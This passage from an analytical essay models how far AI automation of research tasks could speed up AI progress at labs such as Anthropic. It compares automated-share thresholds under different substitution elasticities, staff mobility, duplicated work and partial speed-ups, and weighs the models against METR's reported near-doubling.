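Having AI lead a quarter of research could easily produce less than a doubling. If $f$ were 26% and σ were 0.5, research effort would be about 1.8 times what people would supply alone. If experiments make up two thirds of research input, software would then improve only about 1.2 times as fast. If software accounts for 46% of normal model progress, as Tadepalli assumes, models would improve about 10% faster overall. These assumptions therefore don't explain METR's near-doubling.

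One can turn the calculation round and ask what $f$ would produce the speed-up that METR found. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold increase, it made models improve about 1.7 times as fast. With training compute growing as before, software must have improved about 2.6 times as fast. Research effort then has to be 2.6 times the human level if labour is the only input, or about 17 times if experiments have a weight of two thirds and their compute grew no faster than usual. With AI labour at 100 times human labour, no duplicated work, and no help from AI in the earlier period, the automated share would be:

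| | Labour is the only input | Experiments weigh two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 12% | 46% |
| σ = 0.5 | 38% | 77% |

The index's 26% lies inside this range but matches none of the four values. A higher $f$ is plausible, given how much work Claude does at AL3 without leading it. Alternatively, AI may help researchers choose better experiments, which would weaken the case for weighting experiments so heavily.

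AI still fails the marginal test in all four cases. The test requires 50% in the first row and 91% in the second, and the closest case is 46% in the first row. At the top of METR's range, a threefold increase in pace, the right-hand column would rise to about 91% and 96%, and AI would pass in both rows. The left-hand column would rise to only 21% and 53%, so people would remain the more important input there.

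## Other modelling assumptions that shift the threshold

If σ is 0.5 and labour is the only input, an automated share of 38% would explain the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. This assumes that researchers can move immediately from the tasks AI takes over to the remaining human tasks. If they can't, the required share is 62%. Several other assumptions in the formulas matter about as much.

### Staff who cannot change tasks

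Tadepalli lets the company assign any researcher to any task, and Benjamin Jones assumes that people are equally good at all tasks. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 people and 100 equally important tasks, automating 50 tasks raises the staff on each remaining task from ten to 20 if people can move. If nobody can move, each remaining task still has ten people, and the other 500 people add little to what AI already does.

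With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on research effort is

$$\text{staff can move: } L(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \qquad \text{staff cannot move: } L(1-f)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At an $f$ of 50% and a σ of 0.5, these are the limits of 4 and 2 times human effort given earlier. For any σ, the first limit is $1/(1-f)$ times the second, because moving people to the remaining tasks increases the staff on each by that factor. Without that move, the limit is half as high at 50% automation and a tenth as high at 90%.

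The thresholds rise too. The table assumes that AI labour is 100 times human labour and that new staff divide among tasks in the same proportions as existing staff.

| σ | Staff | Marginal test | Growth test | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | can move | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 1 | cannot move | 50% | 29% | 10% |
| 0.61 | can move | 86% | 78% | 24% |
| 0.61 | cannot move | 95% | 89% | 37% |
| 0.5 | can move | 91% | 86% | 29% |
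| 0.5 | cannot move | 99% | 98% | 50% |

Most laboratories would fall between the two cases. If people who move are half as productive in their new work, the ceiling in the first example is 3. A company could also assign new hires to the human tasks. At the growth rate used earlier, staff numbers rise 2.4-fold in a year, so the new hires would outnumber the original staff. The immobile case therefore describes the first few months after a large advance in AI better than it describes the following years.

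Staff mobility also matters for self-sustaining acceleration, because a company with a fixed staff can't solve the problem by hiring. If nobody can move, Tadepalli's capability returns must be multiplied by σ, which lowers the central value from 3.45 to about 2.1, still above the required 1.

### Counting tasks, hours or dollars

The automated share weights tasks by importance, but records of AI use often just count them. In this invented laboratory, AI can do three of five tasks:

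| Task | Can AI do it? | Hours a week | Cost per hour | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | yes | 25 | $100 | $2,500 |
| Restarting failed runs | yes | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Drafting summaries | yes | 5 | $100 | $500 |
| Interpreting results | no | 40 | $200 | $8,000 |
| Choosing experiments | no | 20 | $400 | $8,000 |

The automated share is 60% by number of tasks, 40% by staff time and 20% by cost. Under Cobb-Douglas, with AI labour at 100 times human labour, a share of 60% passes all three tests, 40% passes the growth and doubling tests, and 20% passes only the doubling test.

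Cost is the best of the three weights, provided the figures come from before automation. Under Cobb-Douglas, an all-human laboratory that minimizes costs spends a share of its budget on each task equal to that task's weight. However, pay is an imperfect guide to importance because it also reflects what other employers would offer.

A simple count of tasks that involve AI can be very far from $f$. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI system of that name, analysed records from 56 people working on the system. AI was involved in 713 of the 739 tasks with a clear answer about AI use, or 96.5%. This count gives a five-minute query the same weight as a week of programming, and it doesn't separate tasks AI could do alone from tasks where it only helped. The developers also asked people how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI. Weighting tasks by those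 estimates would be better, but participants could also rate a task infeasible without AI, and such a task has no pre-automation weight.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, refines the count in another way. To estimate how much of an occupation Claude can perform, it weights each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at it. Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so ignoring success rates would exaggerate $f$ most in jobs made up of long tasks.

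*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes software that would record how researchers divide their time, with separate categories for prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. A shift from research itself to these activities would be strong evidence of automation. But the records, like the staff-time weights in Anthropic's index, would undercount tasks that AI has already taken over.

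### Uneven skill across tasks

Counting AI labour in researcher equivalents suggests that AI is equally good at every task it can do. Benjamin Jones drops this assumption in his 2025 model of AI in research. In the model, machine productivity can vary by task, and a company uses a machine for a task only if it produces more output per dollar than a person.

The automated share depends on prices as well as ability. If AI needs $200 of computing power to do what a researcher does for $150, the task stays with the researcher. Halving the price of computing power would automate it without any improvement in the model. The threshold tables vary the amount of AI labour while holding $f$ fixed, but in practice cheaper AI labour would tend to raise both the amount used and $f$.

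Jones combines the separate productivities into one index:

$$M = \left[\text{average of } m^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $m$ is the productivity of AI at each task it does. When σ is below 1, the index gives most weight to the tasks where AI is weakest. For example, suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at half of its tasks and only equal to a person at the rest. The ordinary average is 50.5, but with σ at 0.5 the index is 3.3, because the company has to put most of its AI labour into the weak half.

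An estimate of AI labour based on the ordinary average would then be about 15 times too high, so an apparent AI-to-human labour ratio of 100 would really be about 6.5. With σ at 0.5, this correction lowers the marginal test's threshold from 91% to 72% and raises the doubling test's from 29% to 30%. The marginal test's threshold falls because AI labour is scarcer, even though uneven skill makes AI less useful.

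Jones also considers AI that does only some of the research machines' work. If these machines take a third of the budget, σ is 0.5, and AI handles half of the machines' tasks, infinitely productive AI makes progress only 1.44 times as fast. If it handled all of their tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, as mentioned earlier.

Jones is more optimistic about software. He expects very capable AI to speed up software design and pure mathematics far more than drug development or particle physics, because nearly all the tasks in the first two fields are cognitive. This reasoning fits ordinary programming better than AI research, where experiments need scarce computing power.

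Jones suggests using benchmarks to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. The best AI system in his 2025 paper could do 21% of them. That result is out of date, and replication doesn't include choosing what to study, but the method would work with current models.

Benchmark averages can be misleading, though, because the effect of an error depends on the task. A score of 90% is good in a mathematics exam, where each answer counts separately, but the same error rate can ruin a program. Companies add checks to deal with this, and Jones notes that AI could be used for more tasks if it could verify its own work.

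He also cites evidence on σ from research itself. In a 2019 study, he and Ahmadpoor estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Every field had a σ below 1, and the median was about 0.5. The study measured substitution between people in a team, which may differ from substitution between tasks. But research teams are more like a laboratory than the whole economy is, and the study's estimate is similar to the economy-wide ones.

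### Better researchers or more of them

Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as

$$N = K\,Q^{\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the computing power that runs AI researchers, $Q$ is the capability of the model, and γ is the rate at which quality makes up for quantity. They define $Q$ so that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by about 2.7. On that scale, earlier studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point is worth 16–35% more copies of the old model. For the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one.

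In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, one more point of capability raises research effort by γ times AI labour's share of research spending. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of about 15% in the main calibration. AI labour would therefore have to take up 51% of research spending if γ is 0.3, and even 100% would fall just short if γ is 0.15. They warn that the range for γ is old and combines two studies of different tasks and models, so neither figure is a forecast.

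The formula assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption, using the example of students and Alec Radford. If some tasks are beyond the weaker model, a better model raises $f$ as well as $N$, so γ alone understates the gain.

The assumption matters most for choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, supposes in its forecasts that AI will become better than the best people at this task. A task model limits the gain from such an improvement. If choosing experiments is 10% of research and σ is 0.5, AI that is infinitely productive at it raises research effort by at most 23%, even if the people who did that work move to other tasks.

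Alternatively, one can treat the quality of experiment choices as a multiplier on the rest of the laboratory's work. If AI picks experiments that teach researchers three times as much on average, progress triples, no matter how small a share of the work goes into choosing them. AI would then pass the doubling test for progress at 10% automation or less. However, running more copies of the same model might add almost nothing, so AI labour could still fail the marginal test.

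The multiplier seems closer to how research works, because the choice of experiments affects the value of every step that follows. Jones points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures extremely well but has not sped up drug design as a whole very much. That case is different because predicting structures is only one step among many. How large the multiplier could become is much less clear. Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers on 64% of decisions, but that rate doesn't measure how much more anyone learned from its choices.

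### Duplicated work

If the doubling test refers to the pace of software progress instead of research effort, the exponent for duplicated work, $\lambda$, enters the condition:

$$R \geq 2^{1/\lambda}\,L$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, research effort has to reach 2.7 times the human level to meet the threshold. When AI labour is 100 times human labour, this raises the automated share needed from 9% to 13% under Cobb-Douglas and from 29% to 39% if $\sigma$ is 0.5.

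| $\lambda$ | Research effort needed | σ = 1 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 2 | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 13% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 19% | 43% | 50% |

The top row uses Chan and colleagues' average of published estimates. Historical growth rates can't settle which row is right because, as Tadepalli explains, they identify the ratio of $\lambda$ to β but not $\lambda$ itself. The doubling test for progress depends on $\lambda$ itself, while the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on it only through this ratio.

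The other two tests don't depend on $\lambda$, but their thresholds also rise if copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do. Suppose a 1% increase in AI labour adds only 0.7% more useful AI work, while a 1% increase in human labour adds the full 1%. Under Cobb-Douglas, the marginal test's threshold then rises from 50% to 59% and the growth test's from 29% to 37%. The 0.7 is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much AI copies duplicate each other's research.

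### Tasks that AI speeds up without taking over

The task model does not account for AI that speeds up tasks researchers still do themselves, such as writing papers. If AI doubled the speed of everybody in a laboratory but could do nothing alone, research effort would be twice what it would be without AI, even though $f$ would be zero.

One solution is to split each task into parts, as Anthropic's index does, which gives this laboratory an $f$ of 50%. If AI labour is 100 times human labour, the CES function then gives a research effort of 2 when σ is near 0, about 4 when σ is 0.5, and 20 when σ is 1. Only a σ near 0 matches the doubling that people experienced. Splitting tasks therefore requires a much lower σ between the parts of one task than between different tasks, which is reasonable, since a paper must be both drafted and corrected.

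Another solution keeps $f$ for full automation and multiplies human labour by a speed-up $s$:

$$R = \left[f^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(sL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If AI makes people 1.5 times as fast at the tasks they keep, the doubling test's threshold falls from 9% to 3% under Cobb-Douglas and from 29% to 13% if σ is 0.5. The marginal test's threshold barely changes, falling from 91% to 89% if σ is 0.5. But the formula counts the speed-up as human labour, so a laboratory whose researchers depended on AI could look as if people did nearly all the work.

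Technical workers told METR that AI speeds up their work by 1.4 to 2 times. Speed-ups of that size would take a laboratory much or all of the way to doubling its research effort with no task fully automated. Self-reports are weak evidence, but the possibility of doubling effort this way is a good reason not to infer $f$ from the doubling test.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) does not use $f$ and instead tracks the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. If the cost falls tenfold for half of the tasks by weight, twofold for 30% and not at all for the rest, the average cost falls by a factor of about 3.9. The measure counts partial help and full automation in the same way. But it averages the logarithms of the cost changes, as a Cobb-Douglas function would, so it does not itself reflect any bottleneck from the tasks that stayed expensive.

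Burtsev accounts for bottlenecks separately, through the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model. Progress becomes self-amplifying when

$$\frac{\text{potential gain} \times \text{fraction that survives}}{\text{rate at which research gets harder}} > 1$$

Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3% but would make further progress 2% harder. If half of the productivity gain is realised, the ratio of realised gain to added difficulty is 0.75. If better review raises the realised share to 80%, the ratio rises to 1.2, even though AI can do no more tasks than before. A laboratory can therefore keep many people in the process and still have a ratio above 1, as long as they evaluate and use AI's work efficiently.

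Burtsev also allows laboratories to learn from one another. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain 0.4 from the other's. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but learning from each other raises each laboratory's ratio to 1.1, which is enough. A threshold calculated for an isolated laboratory is therefore too high for laboratories that quickly learn from one another.
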